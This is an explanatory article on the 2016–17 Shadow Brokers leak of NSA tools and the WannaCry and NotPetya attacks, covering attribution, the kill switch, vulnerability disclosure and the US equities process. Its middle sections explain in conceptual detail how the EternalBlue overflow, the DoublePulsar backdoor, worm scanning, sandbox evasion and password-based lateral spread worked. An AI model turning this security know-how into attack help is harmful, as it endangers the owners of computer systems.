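# The Shadow Brokers leak of NSA exploits and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks

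## The leak and the two attacks in outline

The Shadow Brokers are a group, never publicly identified, that in 2016 and 2017 published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Their most serious release came on 14 April 2017. Within 74 days, two destructive programs had used one of its tools, EternalBlue, to spread across the world. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also demanded payment, but its victims could not have recovered their files by paying. Nobody could recall the tools once they were on the internet, but most of the world's Windows computers came through both attacks unharmed, for reasons that are less clear.

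### The basic terms

Suppose a popular door lock springs open if someone taps it in one particular spot. The weak spot is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a product do what its maker did not intend. A hammer shaped to hit that spot every time is an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day until the maker issues a fix, which is called a patch. For a lock, the patch might be a metal plate posted to every customer. It protects only the doors on which owners fit it, and many owners won't. A worm has no real equivalent in burglary. It would be a hammer that opens a door, makes copies of itself inside the house and sends them to try other doors, with nobody holding it.

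EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. It gave an attacker remote control of any unpatched machine reachable through the first version of that protocol. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017 in security bulletin MS17-010. EternalBlue was a zero-day exploit while the NSA held it in secret, and people often still call it one, but Microsoft had patched every version of Windows it still supported by the time the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Owners of older versions such as Windows XP had no patch until 13 May, the day after WannaCry struck, unless they paid for special support.

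### The Shadow Brokers and the theft

The Shadow Brokers announced themselves on 13 August 2016 with a Twitter post that led to a set of encrypted files and instructions for opening some of them. They said they had taken the files from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for an exceptionally skilled team of hackers widely believed to be part of the NSA. Outsiders were at first unsure whether the files were real, but within a week journalists had authenticated them by comparing them with documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the agency in 2013. The Shadow Brokers held an auction, found no satisfactory buyer, and over the following months alternated between offering tools for sale and giving them away.

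How the Shadow Brokers got the files remains unclear. Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) relays a New York Times report that, after 15 months, investigators from the FBI and the NSA's counterintelligence arm, Q Group, still could not tell whether the cause was an outside hack, probably Russian, a leak by an insider, or both. The simplest version of the hacking theory is that someone broke into a server the NSA used for its operations and found the tools there. US intelligence officials objected, according to IBTimes UK, that the Shadow Brokers had also published an internal NSA slide presentation, which should never have been on such a server.

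The insider theory also has difficulties. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, Schneier (2017) argued that a foreign government with a mole in the NSA would not publish the mole's material while that person was still in danger, since no one would ever spy for it again. He therefore guessed that any mole was already under arrest when the posts began. An obvious candidate was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in August 2016 after finding a vast hoard of secret documents at his home in Maryland. Martin cannot have been the publisher, because the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody, but the files may still have come from his hoard. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. His plea did not establish who had published the tools.

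An agency that does not know who holds its tools, or how many copies they have made, cannot arrest them or seize the copies.

### From the first post to the second worm

| Date | Event | Days before or after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first post | 213 before |
| 8 January 2017 | They offer a set of Windows tools for sale | 65 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues the patch, MS17-010 | 0 |
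| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers release the Windows tools, including EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 after |

Official accounts do not always mention the January offer. In the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) over WannaCry, the FBI agent Nathan Shields begins with the March patch and moves directly to the release, which he dates to 15 April. emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), a critical commentary on the FBI's case, objects to the omission because the NSA knew that the files on offer in January included the SMB exploit. The January offer makes the patch look like a response to a leak already in progress, and the NSA had in fact warned Microsoft. Leaving it out makes Microsoft seem to have fixed the flaw by luck a month before the release.

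Once an exploit is public, other people study and rewrite it, some of them for respectable reasons. On 18 and 21 April, during the 28 days between the release and WannaCry, an analyst at RiskSense, a private security company, published research on how the exploit worked. On 9 May the company posted its own reconstruction of the code so that professional testers could check whether their clients' machines were vulnerable. WannaCry began to spread three days later, and researchers at the defence company BAE Systems concluded that its creators had probably copied at least part of the RiskSense version. WannaCry might still have existed without RiskSense, since the original exploit was already public.

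Anyone who installed MS17-010 in the 31 days before the release was safe from EternalBlue before the public had seen it. Administrators had had 59 days to patch when WannaCry struck on 12 May. When NotPetya struck on 27 June, they had had 105 days and had seen what WannaCry did to those who waited. Despite the extra time to patch, NotPetya was not much milder than WannaCry, at least for the companies it reached, in part because it could also spread with stolen passwords, which MS17-010 did nothing to prevent.

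### Who launched the attacks

The United States has charged North Korean hackers over WannaCry and Russian military officers over NotPetya. The WannaCry charges came in a 2018 criminal complaint, in which an agent swears before a judge to facts that give probable cause for an arrest. The NotPetya charges came in a 2020 grand jury indictment, which sets out what the accused allegedly did but need not explain how investigators found out. Writers often call both documents indictments, but the difference affects how much an outsider can check.

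In the US Department of Justice's complaint, Shields accuses the programmer Park Jin Hyok of belonging to the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers working for the North Korean government. Security companies had found two earlier versions of WannaCry, one from February 2017 and one from March and April, which did not use EternalBlue and reached few victims. Shields argues that the same people wrote both of these and the one used in the attack. The core components of all three were nearly identical, and no one had published the source code a stranger would have needed to build the later versions. The ransom notes in the second and third versions both listed their author as "Messi", and whoever cashed out the ransoms from those two versions used the same uncommon test release of the Tor browser.

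The second step connects the early versions to older crimes. The February version contained a distinctive data table used to disguise its traffic as ordinary encrypted web browsing. Investigators had found the same table in malware from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and from break-ins at several banks. In 2016, someone using a North Korean internet address connected to a machine that later helped control the second version. Someone at another North Korean address visited the RiskSense analyst's website on five days between 23 April and 12 May 2017.

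Most of these items are weak individually. Plenty of people read security blogs, and Shields himself concedes that some of his technical similarities prove little alone. Resemblances in code can also be planted. US prosecutors later accused the Russian officers in the NotPetya case of imitating the Lazarus Group's software to mislead investigators. The trail of email accounts, devices and servers would have been much harder to plant. The FBI assembled it from about 100 search warrants and about 85 formal requests to foreign governments, and some of it is years older than WannaCry. It makes a good case that the Lazarus Group was responsible. The case against Park himself is thinner. It relies on accounts that link his employer, a North Korean front company, to aliases the hackers used, which is stronger evidence that he belonged to the group than that he wrote WannaCry. The US Department of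 Justice later announced an indictment of Park and two other men as members of North Korean military intelligence units. North Korea denies any part in the attack.

In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. The jurors alleged that the officers had tampered with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses use to file their taxes, and that on 27 June, from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time, they diverted the update traffic to their own server in France. The jurors also alleged that several of the officers celebrated afterwards.

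This detail suggests that investigators had server records and some access to the officers' communications, though the indictment does not set out the underlying proof. The US Department of Justice thanked Ukrainian authorities, British intelligence services, Google and Cisco, among others, for their help in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020). Outsiders cannot verify the alleged celebration, but there is independent evidence for the route through M.E.Doc. Security companies found the tampered updates themselves in the weeks after the attack, and one of them, ESET, attributed the outbreak to a group it had already linked to earlier sabotage in Ukraine. Russia denies involvement.

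According to the indictment, the officers published their first doctored M.E.Doc update on 14 April 2017, the same day that the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. They must therefore have been inside the accounting company's systems before they could have used anything from the public release. The leak gave NotPetya an additional way to spread once it was inside a network.

Both sets of charges are still accusations, as the US Department of Justice stressed each time, including in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The law presumes the defendants innocent.

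### Three kinds of defence and the rival explanations

Defenders can try to limit the harm from a dangerous tool through containment, adaptation and outbreak response. Containment means keeping the tool in few hands, or getting leaked copies back. It had failed by 14 April 2017 at the latest, and arguably eight months earlier. Adaptation means changing the targets so that the tool does less harm to them. Administrators could do this most obviously by installing MS17-010, but also by switching off the old version of SMB or blocking it at the edge of the network. Outbreak response covers what people do once a worm is already spreading. On 12 May the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web domain that WannaCry tried to contact before it did anything else. This activated what turned out to be a kill switch, because the program stopped if the domain answered. Some English hospital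 organisations disconnected their systems that day as a precaution, which was a more disruptive form of outbreak response.

The categories can overlap. Microsoft's patch for Windows XP on 13 May was adaptation during an outbreak. The NSA had failed at containment, but it still knew what it had lost, and it warned Microsoft, which created a chance for adaptation.

There are several possible explanations for why WannaCry did not spread further, and the most obvious is the patch. Shields states that WannaCry's final version could spread only to unpatched computers, so it could not spread to any machine whose owner had installed the patch in the 59 days between its release and the attack. But hundreds of thousands of owners had not installed it, and we cannot tell from the existence of a patch how many others had.

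Hutchins registered WannaCry's kill switch domain a little over seven hours after the first infections, when North America and much of Asia had so far escaped the worst. Those who stress the kill switch argue from this timing that many unpatched machines survived because the worm stopped, and that patching deserves less of the credit. But researchers never found a kill switch in NotPetya, so something else must have limited that attack.

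Firewalls may explain why some unpatched computers escaped WannaCry. To enter a network from the internet, the worm needed at least one vulnerable computer there that accepted incoming SMB connections. If a firewall blocked those connections, unpatched computers on the network were safe from that route, and their owners may never have known they were at risk.

The attackers also made mistakes, and not all of them wanted to do the greatest possible damage. WannaCry had no automatic way to match a payment to the victim who made it, and only about 330 victims had paid by early August. When the security company Kryptos Logic tested the worm on Windows XP, the machines tended to crash before it could encrypt anything. The kill switch may also have been a mistake. The NotPetya attackers started from Ukrainian tax software, and the day after the attack ESET estimated that 80% of infections were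 in Ukraine. A worm released to hurt one country may do limited harm elsewhere, whatever the defenders do.

These explanations overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added together. A patched computer behind a firewall had two protections against the same worm, and removing only one would have made no difference to its owner. The value of the kill switch likewise depends on how many machines were still both unpatched and reachable when Hutchins registered the domain. To divide the credit, one would need to count such machines and know exactly what each worm could do to them.

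## How the exploit and the worms worked

The MS17-010 patch protected a computer from WannaCry but not from NotPetya, which could also log in with stolen passwords. An office that had patched nearly all its machines was therefore nearly safe from WannaCry but could still lose all of them to NotPetya.

### EternalBlue and DoublePulsar

When a request arrives over SMB, the receiving computer sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, to hold its contents. If a program writes more data to the buffer than it can hold, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who can choose what the excess contains may be able to take control of the machine.

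EternalBlue causes an overflow of this kind by exploiting an arithmetic mistake. The first version of SMB accepts lists of file attributes (extra labels attached to a file) in a format left over from the 1980s operating system OS/2. Windows has to convert these lists to its own format. *Working mechanism of Eternalblue and its application in ransomworm* (Liu, 2021) explains that the receiving computer first drops any entries that run past the list's declared length and sets aside a buffer just big enough for the rest. It should then replace the declared length with the new, smaller one. But Windows stores the length in two halves, and the faulty code updates only the lower half.

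The same mistake is easier to see in decimal. Suppose a list has a declared length of 10,000, and the computer calculates that the correct length, without the last entry, is 9,950. It should write 09950 over 10000. Instead it changes only the last four digits, leaves the 1 in front, and ends up with 19,950. It has made room for 9,950 but converts the list as if its length were 19,950, so it also converts the entry it had dropped and writes it past the end of the buffer.

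That entry, which the attacker has prepared, lands on a neighbouring buffer that belongs to another part of the Windows networking software and contains two addresses. One determines where in memory the computer will put the next data to arrive on a connection, and the other determines what code it will run when the connection closes. EternalBlue overwrites both so that they point to the same place. The attacker then sends a program and closes the connection, which makes the computer run the program.

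The exploit works only if the right buffer is next to the overflowing one, so EternalBlue first uses a series of other connections to arrange the memory. This makes success likely but not certain. Check Point Research counts three bugs that the exploit uses. The miscalculated length causes the overflow, and the other two help the attacker send a list longer than the protocol should allow and reserve the space for it.

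The attacker needs no password because the vulnerable computers accept these messages from users who haven't logged in. The attacker's program runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it has full control of the machine.

DoublePulsar is a small backdoor that runs in the kernel and accepts commands over SMB. It spares an intruder from repeating the EternalBlue exploit, which can fail, for every new task. It can confirm that it is present, remove itself, or run any code the sender supplies. The last command lets a worm spread by sending a copy of itself. People who did not install the backdoor can also use it. According to Recorded Future's *WannaCry Ransomware Analysis*, which relays findings from Cisco's Talos research team, WannaCry looked for DoublePulsar on each target and used EternalBlue only if the backdoor was missing.

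### WannaCry from scan to ransom note

Malwarebytes' *How did the WannaCry ransomworm spread?* presents evidence, partly from captured network traffic, that WannaCry first reached its victims through a search of the internet for computers that accepted SMB connections from outside. Early reports had suggested phishing emails, which Microsoft initially considered a strong possibility. BAE Systems' *WanaCrypt0r Ransomworm* (2017) reports that more than 1.5 million devices had the relevant port open, though many of these may not have been vulnerable.

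On each new computer, WannaCry first tried to contact its kill switch domain, which had a long, meaningless name. If the domain didn't respond, it started looking for more computers to infect and encrypting files.

WannaCry searched for victims on both the local network and the wider internet. On the local network, it worked out the range of possible addresses, typically 254 in a small office, and tried every one. On the internet, it tried random addresses, running up to 128 searches at once. When a random address accepted SMB connections, it tried the neighbouring addresses too, since one exposed computer often means that others are nearby. It sent each computer it reached a short query to check whether the MS17-010 patch was missing. If so, WannaCry installed the backdoor, unless it was already there, and sent a copy of itself, which began again with the domain check.

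The exploit code worked only on Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems. Computers running Windows 10 therefore escaped WannaCry, as Microsoft pointed out at the time, so a machine might have survived even if its owner had not installed the MS17-010 patch promptly. The patch kept WannaCry out but did not remove a copy already on the machine. Peter Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, notes that a computer infected before its owner patched it would go on attacking others.

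WannaCry's encryption component was more polished than its worm. It looked for well over a hundred types of file, including documents, photographs and databases, and shut down database and mail programs that might have been using them. It also deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps automatically. It then demanded $300 in Bitcoin, in a message available in 28 language versions, and offered to decrypt a few files for free to prove that recovery was possible. But according to the US Department of Justice's complaint, victims who paid do not appear to have got their files back.

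### The kill switch

MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is Marcus Hutchins's own account of 12 May, posted on his blog the next day. At about 2:30 p.m., he found an online forum for British security professionals full of reports of ransomware in hospitals. One infected hospital would not have surprised him, but simultaneous infections across the country suggested that the ransomware was spreading by itself. He got a copy from a fellow researcher, ran it on an isolated test machine, and saw it try to contact an unregistered domain, which he then registered.

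Hutchins registered the domain as part of his job, without knowing that this would stop the worm. Criminals often control infected computers through web domains, and he looked for such domains that the criminals had not yet registered or whose registration had lapsed. He had registered several thousand in the previous year. He pointed each one at a sinkhole, a server that records which computers try to connect, so that he could measure the infection and help warn the victims. Mackenzie also credits a colleague, Jamie Hankins, with the registration.

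A few seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos asked Hutchins for his copy of WannaCry but could not get it to do anything, and neither of them understood why. Hutchins was busy keeping his servers from collapsing under the traffic, and it was early evening before he asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to a different domain. The employee concluded that registering the domain had set off the encryption, but Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had posted the opposite conclusion on Twitter. To find out which was right, Hutchins ran WannaCry with the domain working, and nothing happened. When he blocked his test machine from reaching the domain and ran it again, it encrypted his files.

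The kill switch did not protect every computer. Many companies route their web traffic through an intermediary server called a proxy, which WannaCry could not use. On those networks the check could fail even though the domain was now live, and the worm would continue. The check could also fail on networks with no internet connection, which include some hospital systems. Microsoft advised administrators to set up a working copy of the domain inside their own networks and warned them not to block the real one, as they might naturally do with a suspicious address. The kill switch also did nothing for files that WannaCry had already encrypted. It stopped only versions of the worm that contained the check, so anyone could remove the check and release the worm again, as some people soon did.

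Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there, but there are two main hypotheses. The first is that the group wanted a way to call off the attack. The obvious objection is that anyone could do so by buying the domain name. The group could have registered the domain themselves and kept it inactive until they needed it, or used a signal only they could send.

The other hypothesis, which Hutchins favoured and Mackenzie also considers more likely, is that the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers study malicious programs in sandboxes, sealed test environments that often imitate the internet. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even if the address does not exist. A program can therefore test for a sandbox by contacting a nonexistent domain, and shut down if it gets an answer, before anyone sees what it does. Hutchins pointed out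 that Necurs, an existing piece of malware, used a better version of this trick, trying five random domains and quitting if they all returned the same IP address. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that could reach it shut down as if it were in a sandbox.

The sandbox hypothesis explains why the domain was unregistered, which is hard to explain if the domain was meant as an off switch. But BAE Systems raised the possibility that the worm may have escaped while it was still being tested. If its developers used the exploit code that RiskSense posted on 9 May, they had at most three days to build it. This makes the off switch somewhat more plausible, because someone testing a worm would have good reason to want a crude way of stopping it, and might not have got round to removing it or making it secure.

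### NotPetya from software update to wiped disk

NotPetya got into companies through an update to M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax software, so it did not need to find an open SMB port. Microsoft (2017) recorded the M.E.Doc updater running NotPetya at about 10:30 GMT on 27 June. Earlier evidence for this route had been circumstantial. A computer with every Windows patch installed would still have run NotPetya, because its owner had allowed the updater to install software.

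Once inside a computer, NotPetya looked for passwords. Windows keeps users' login details in memory so that they do not have to retype their passwords every time they open a shared folder, and a program with enough privileges can read them. NotPetya carried a program for doing this that shared some code with Mimikatz, a widely used tool for the same purpose. NotPetya also collected login details that users had saved for connecting to other computers. EternalBlue gets into a computer without a password and does not collect any, although a New York Fed study of NotPetya's economic damage describes it as the tool that harvested them.

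NotPetya then looked for other machines on the victim's networks. It searched nearby addresses when running on an ordinary office computer, but on certain servers it could get a list of the computers on every part of the network. Unlike WannaCry, it did not try random addresses across the internet. But companies' internal networks often cross borders, and after the first infections in Ukraine, Microsoft saw others in 64 more countries.

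NotPetya could use a stolen password to copy itself through ordinary file sharing to another computer where the password worked. It then started the copy with PsExec or WMIC, two Microsoft tools that administrators use to run programs on remote machines. Patching could not stop this method because it exploited no software flaw. The target computer received a valid login from an account with the right permissions, followed by a routine administrative command. Companies could not simply ban the tools either, because they need some way to manage their computers remotely, and an attacker with valid passwords can use whichever one remains. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) therefore recommends focusing on protecting passwords.

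NotPetya also carried two of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers had leaked, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. EternalRomance attacks a different flaw in the first version of SMB and also gives the attacker control of the kernel. MS17-010 fixed both flaws, so the exploits worked only on machines without the patch. If NotPetya found certain other programs running on a computer, it skipped the exploits and relied on passwords.

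NotPetya restarted the computer at least ten minutes after infecting it. Before the restart, it encrypted the user's files and, if it had enough privileges, replaced the small program that starts Windows. After the restart, the screen showed what looked like a routine disk check, and later a ransom demand. In some cases NotPetya overwrote the start of the disk with junk instead of encrypting it.

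Accounts differ on how far the ransom demand was a sham from the start. In its first analysis, on the day of the attack, Microsoft found that NotPetya encrypted each drive's file key with a second key that belonged to the attackers, and put the result in the ransom note. This is normal for ransomware, and in principle it might have let the attackers unlock some files. By February 2018 Microsoft had concluded that NotPetya was clearly a wiper, because it had no system for registering each victim's key so that the attackers could send it back. Victims also could not report a payment once the email provider had closed the attackers' account.

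NotPetya had no kill switch, but an analyst found that it would not run on a computer that already had a file with a particular name in the Windows folder. This worked more like a vaccine, because somebody had to put the file on each machine before NotPetya reached it.

### One unpatched machine in a hundred

In a hypothetical office with 100 Windows 7 computers on one network, 99 have the MS17-010 patch. Everyone forgot to patch the last one, which sits in a storeroom. An administrator is logged in to it, and her account controls every computer in the office.

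If WannaCry reaches the storeroom machine, it encrypts the files there and tries to infect the other 99 computers. It can't, because they all have the patch. The administrator's password is in memory, but WannaCry can't steal or use it, so the office loses only one computer.

Now suppose NotPetya arrives instead, through M.E.Doc on the accountant's computer, which has the patch. It finds the accountant's password, but this gives it no control over any other machine. It tries its exploits on the other 99 computers, and they work only on the storeroom machine, where it finds the administrator's password. It uses that password to log in to the remaining 98 computers and run itself on each, so the office loses all 100.

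Patching the storeroom machine would have saved the other 98 in this example. But if the administrator had been fixing a printer for the accountant, NotPetya would have found her password on the first computer, and the office would have lost all 100 machines even if every one had been patched. The administrator's habits matter as much as the patch because NotPetya could take over only accounts that were in use on an infected machine or whose passwords someone had saved there. If she had logged out, or used an account that controlled only the storeroom machine, the damage in the original example would have stopped at two computers.

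Microsoft describes one organisation that had installed the MS17-010 patch on 97% of its machines, yet NotPetya still infected it from end to end. Microsoft does not name the organisation or say how many computers it had, and a single case cannot show how often this happened. But Microsoft also found that, in the attacks it investigated, NotPetya spread mostly by impersonating users and less by exploiting the SMB flaws.

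The patch may still have limited NotPetya's spread. Microsoft attributes the small role of the exploits to organisations having rushed to install MS17-010 after WannaCry, which left NotPetya with fewer machines to exploit. If they had not done so, EternalBlue might have accounted for many more of the infections, including some on networks where NotPetya found no useful passwords. But the patch did not protect machines that NotPetya could reach with passwords it had found.

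### How much work the attackers had to do

BlackBerry (2017) judged that breaking into a vulnerable computer with the leaked tools took "nearly no skill." Building EternalBlue into a worm that runs unattended was harder, because someone had to work out what the exploit sent over the network and reproduce it in a form that other programs could use.

Security researchers did much of this work in public. The NSA's developers had left readable text and function calls in the leaked kit, which helped speed up Microsoft's analysis (copied on Vulners, a database of security flaws). RiskSense's reconstruction was especially convenient because one of its last changes made part of the code easier to transfer to another programming language. BAE Systems found that the network messages in WannaCry were identical to those in the published version, and thought WannaCry's developers had copied them "most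 likely without even understanding" how the exploit worked.

Liu later compared WannaCry's exploit with the one in Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testers, and found almost no difference. Both went through the same stages in nearly the same order, and WannaCry's developers had stored the prepared messages inside the worm. The Metasploit version was a public reconstruction of the NSA's exploit, written in part by the RiskSense analyst who had studied EternalBlue in April. The resemblance is therefore consistent with copying from RiskSense, but copying the leaked tool directly would be expected to produce much the same result. Liu also reports that NotPetya's exploit, once decrypted, was almost identical to the original, but gives no details of that comparison. The encryption probably helped to hide the exploit from antivirus software, since widely copied code is easy to recognise.

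Neither group of attackers seems to have improved the exploit much, but the attacks still took skill. BAE Systems considered WannaCry's author an experienced malware developer, despite the borrowed worm code, and the NotPetya attackers also had to compromise a software company. EternalBlue saved both groups the hardest step, finding an unknown flaw in Windows and exploiting it reliably.

Before WannaCry used EternalBlue, it could already spread quickly inside a network, but getting into the network was slow. The security company Symantec found that in February 2017 the attackers used a variant of Mimikatz to steal passwords at a single organisation and infected more than 100 of its computers within two minutes. In one of the attacks that began in late March, they stole passwords, waited three days, scanned the network, waited two more days, and then copied WannaCry from one machine to another.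 Symantec knew of at least five victims from that period. With EternalBlue, the version that appeared on 12 May could break into new networks without anyone directing it.

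## Secrecy, disclosure and attempts to recover the tools

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. The main source for this period is *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post report. Its most important details come from former NSA employees and officials who spoke anonymously, and the NSA did not respond to the Post's questions.

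### Why the NSA kept the flaw

The former employees said this was because the exploit worked extremely well. One called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Nearly every organisation that interested the NSA ran Windows, so a single flaw could give the agency access to a great many of them.

They also said that early versions of EternalBlue often crashed the target, so it was nicknamed EternalBlueScreen, after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. At first a senior supervisor had to approve its use against each target. The NSA's developers made it more stable within a few years, but one former employee still feared that a target would notice the exploit and use it against the United States. The entire Defense Department would then have been vulnerable, because an attacker needed only a foothold inside the network. Some officials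 discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it.

The employee worried that a target would detect EternalBlue in use, which could have happened even without a theft from the NSA. The danger to the government shrank as the US military and many other institutions updated their most vulnerable software. Critics quoted in the Daily Herald asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the tools in 2014, before these updates began.

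These claims are hard to check. Former employees may exaggerate the value of a tool they were proud of, and the successes they had in mind are secret. The nickname is at least plausible, since EternalBlue has to arrange the target's memory before the overflow and can crash Windows if that fails.

### The warning to Microsoft

The date of the NSA's warning is also uncertain. A former senior official in the Obama administration told the Post that the Shadow Brokers' first release, in August 2016, set off a debate inside the government. Officials decided that the NSA would alert the affected companies because the exploits had lost some of their intelligence value. If this is right, they made the decision before the administration left office on 20 January 2017. But the decision may have covered only the tools in the August release, which attacked equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet.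 The Post says only that the warning about EternalBlue came some time after the NSA learned that the exploit had been stolen. Goodin points out this gap in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. Microsoft would not confirm to him that the NSA was its source.

The agency may have missed an earlier chance to warn companies about some of its stolen tools. Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report, also from anonymous sources, on the FBI-led inquiry into the August release. Investigators had come to doubt that a leaker like Snowden was responsible or that Russia had hacked NSA headquarters. They thought it more likely that someone working for the NSA had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and had soon admitted it. The NSA did not warn the manufacturers. It watched for signs that foreign hackers were using the tools and saw none.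 Nobody has shown that EternalBlue was on the same computer, but the episode suggests that the NSA did not consider a possible loss enough reason to disclose a flaw.

The Shadow Brokers' offer of 8 January 2017 made it much harder to justify waiting. They listed their Windows tools by name and version number, and emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) shows that the files they released on 14 April matched the list. The NSA therefore had at least 96 days' notice of what might come out. About a week after the offer, US-CERT, the government team that issued public warnings about software flaws, responded to talk of a possible SMB flaw by advising administrators to switch off the first version of the protocol and block SMB at the edge of their networks. Administrators who switched off that version in January were protected from EternalBlue two months before the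 patch existed.

Microsoft normally issues patches on the second Tuesday of each month. On 14 February it called off that month's release, which Goodin says it had never done before. In *February 2017 security update release* (2017), Microsoft blamed a "last minute issue" that could affect some customers, and the next day it postponed everything to 14 March. The March patches included MS17-010, the SMB fix, so the delay later looked suspicious. Perhaps that fix was the "last minute issue", or the NSA's warning had arrived at an awkward moment.

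Microsoft was also due to begin combining its patches into large single updates that month, and Ullrich (2017), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday Delayed*, suggested on the day that this change might have caused the delay. Both explanations could be true, because it is harder to leave out one faulty fix when all the fixes come in one package. If the SMB fix was ready in February, the cancellation reduced the time administrators had to patch before WannaCry from 87 days to 59. If Microsoft was still working on the fix, the cancellation did not delay protection against EternalBlue.

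Microsoft did not credit anyone with finding the flaws that MS17-010 fixed. This is uncommon, and a spokesperson told Goodin that one possible reason is that the finder asked not to be named.

When the Shadow Brokers released the Windows tools on 14 April, many experts took them for zero-days. In *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks*, Roberts (2017) relays partly joking advice to turn Windows computers off for a few days. Late that night Microsoft published *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), which listed 12 exploits from the release. Microsoft had already fixed nine of them, and the other three did not work on any version of Windows or its Exchange mail server that it still supported. One update, MS17-010, had fixed four: EternalBlue, EternalRomance, EternalChampion and EternalSynergy.

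This list is better evidence that Microsoft was warned than the anonymous officials' claims. One bulletin fixed the flaws behind four exploits from the same secret collection, nine weeks after thieves had advertised the collection for sale. That is hard to explain unless someone who knew the collection tipped Microsoft off, and the NSA is by far the most likely source.

Another statement Microsoft made that day seems to suggest otherwise. It told The Intercept that nobody except reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers". As emptywheel noticed, this wording does not rule out an earlier warning from the NSA. If the NSA had told Microsoft about a vulnerability in January or February, it would not have been discussing released materials, because the Shadow Brokers had not yet released them.

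The public got much less warning than Microsoft did. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained to the Post that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. An unnamed Homeland Security official told Reuters (*The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus*, 2017) that the department had begun an "aggressive awareness campaign" among its industry partners shortly after the March patch. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a public alert issued the day after the April release, directed people to Microsoft's list and warned that unsupported software was especially at risk.

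Discretion in March was partly justified, because attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, and a loud announcement would have shown them where to look. But the most dangerous people already had a working exploit, and the experts' alarm on 14 April suggests that few experts had understood the purpose of the March bulletin. Officials could have stressed the patch's importance without explaining how they knew.

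### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. Schneier dates the process to 2010 in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, while the Post dates it to 2014. The policy existed from 2010, but agencies made little use of it until the White House revived it in 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, then published some of the questions officials should ask, including how much of the country's critical infrastructure relies on the software, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

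It is unclear whether EternalBlue ever went through this process. The policy applies to flaws that the government discovered after 16 February 2010. Agencies can submit older ones, but don't have to. Schneier takes the Post's "more than five years" to imply that the NSA discovered the flaw after the policy began, but the phrase implies only that the agency was using it by early 2012. The NSA may have found it years earlier.

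The White House published a full charter for the process on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces the accompanying statement. Under the charter, an agency that discovers a zero-day submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members. These include the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Commerce, State, the Treasury and Homeland Security. Any of them can dispute the submitting agency's recommendation. The members try to reach consensus, and vote if they can't. If they decide to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the software's maker, within seven working days if possible. If they decide to keep it secret, they reconsider it every year.

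Annual reviews would have brought EternalBlue before the other departments several times between 2012 and 2016. They might well have sided with the NSA each time, since they would have been weighing known intelligence benefits against a theft that nobody expected. The charter also has gaps. It allows exceptions for flaws the government learns about under confidentiality agreements, and it sets no standard for how securely agencies must store the exploits they keep. The lack of a storage standard is more relevant to EternalBlue, because the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret would have done much less harm if the exploit had not been stolen.

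Outsiders can see little of how the process works in practice. An unnamed source told Reuters in May 2017 that the review meetings had become less frequent under President Trump. Two senators, Ron Johnson and Brian Schatz, proposed putting the process into law, but their bill did not pass. Congress later required annual reports, and Senator Ron Wyden released a summary for 2023 showing that the government had disclosed 39 flaws that year. Ten of these had been through the process in earlier years. The summary did not include the number of flaws that the government kept secret.

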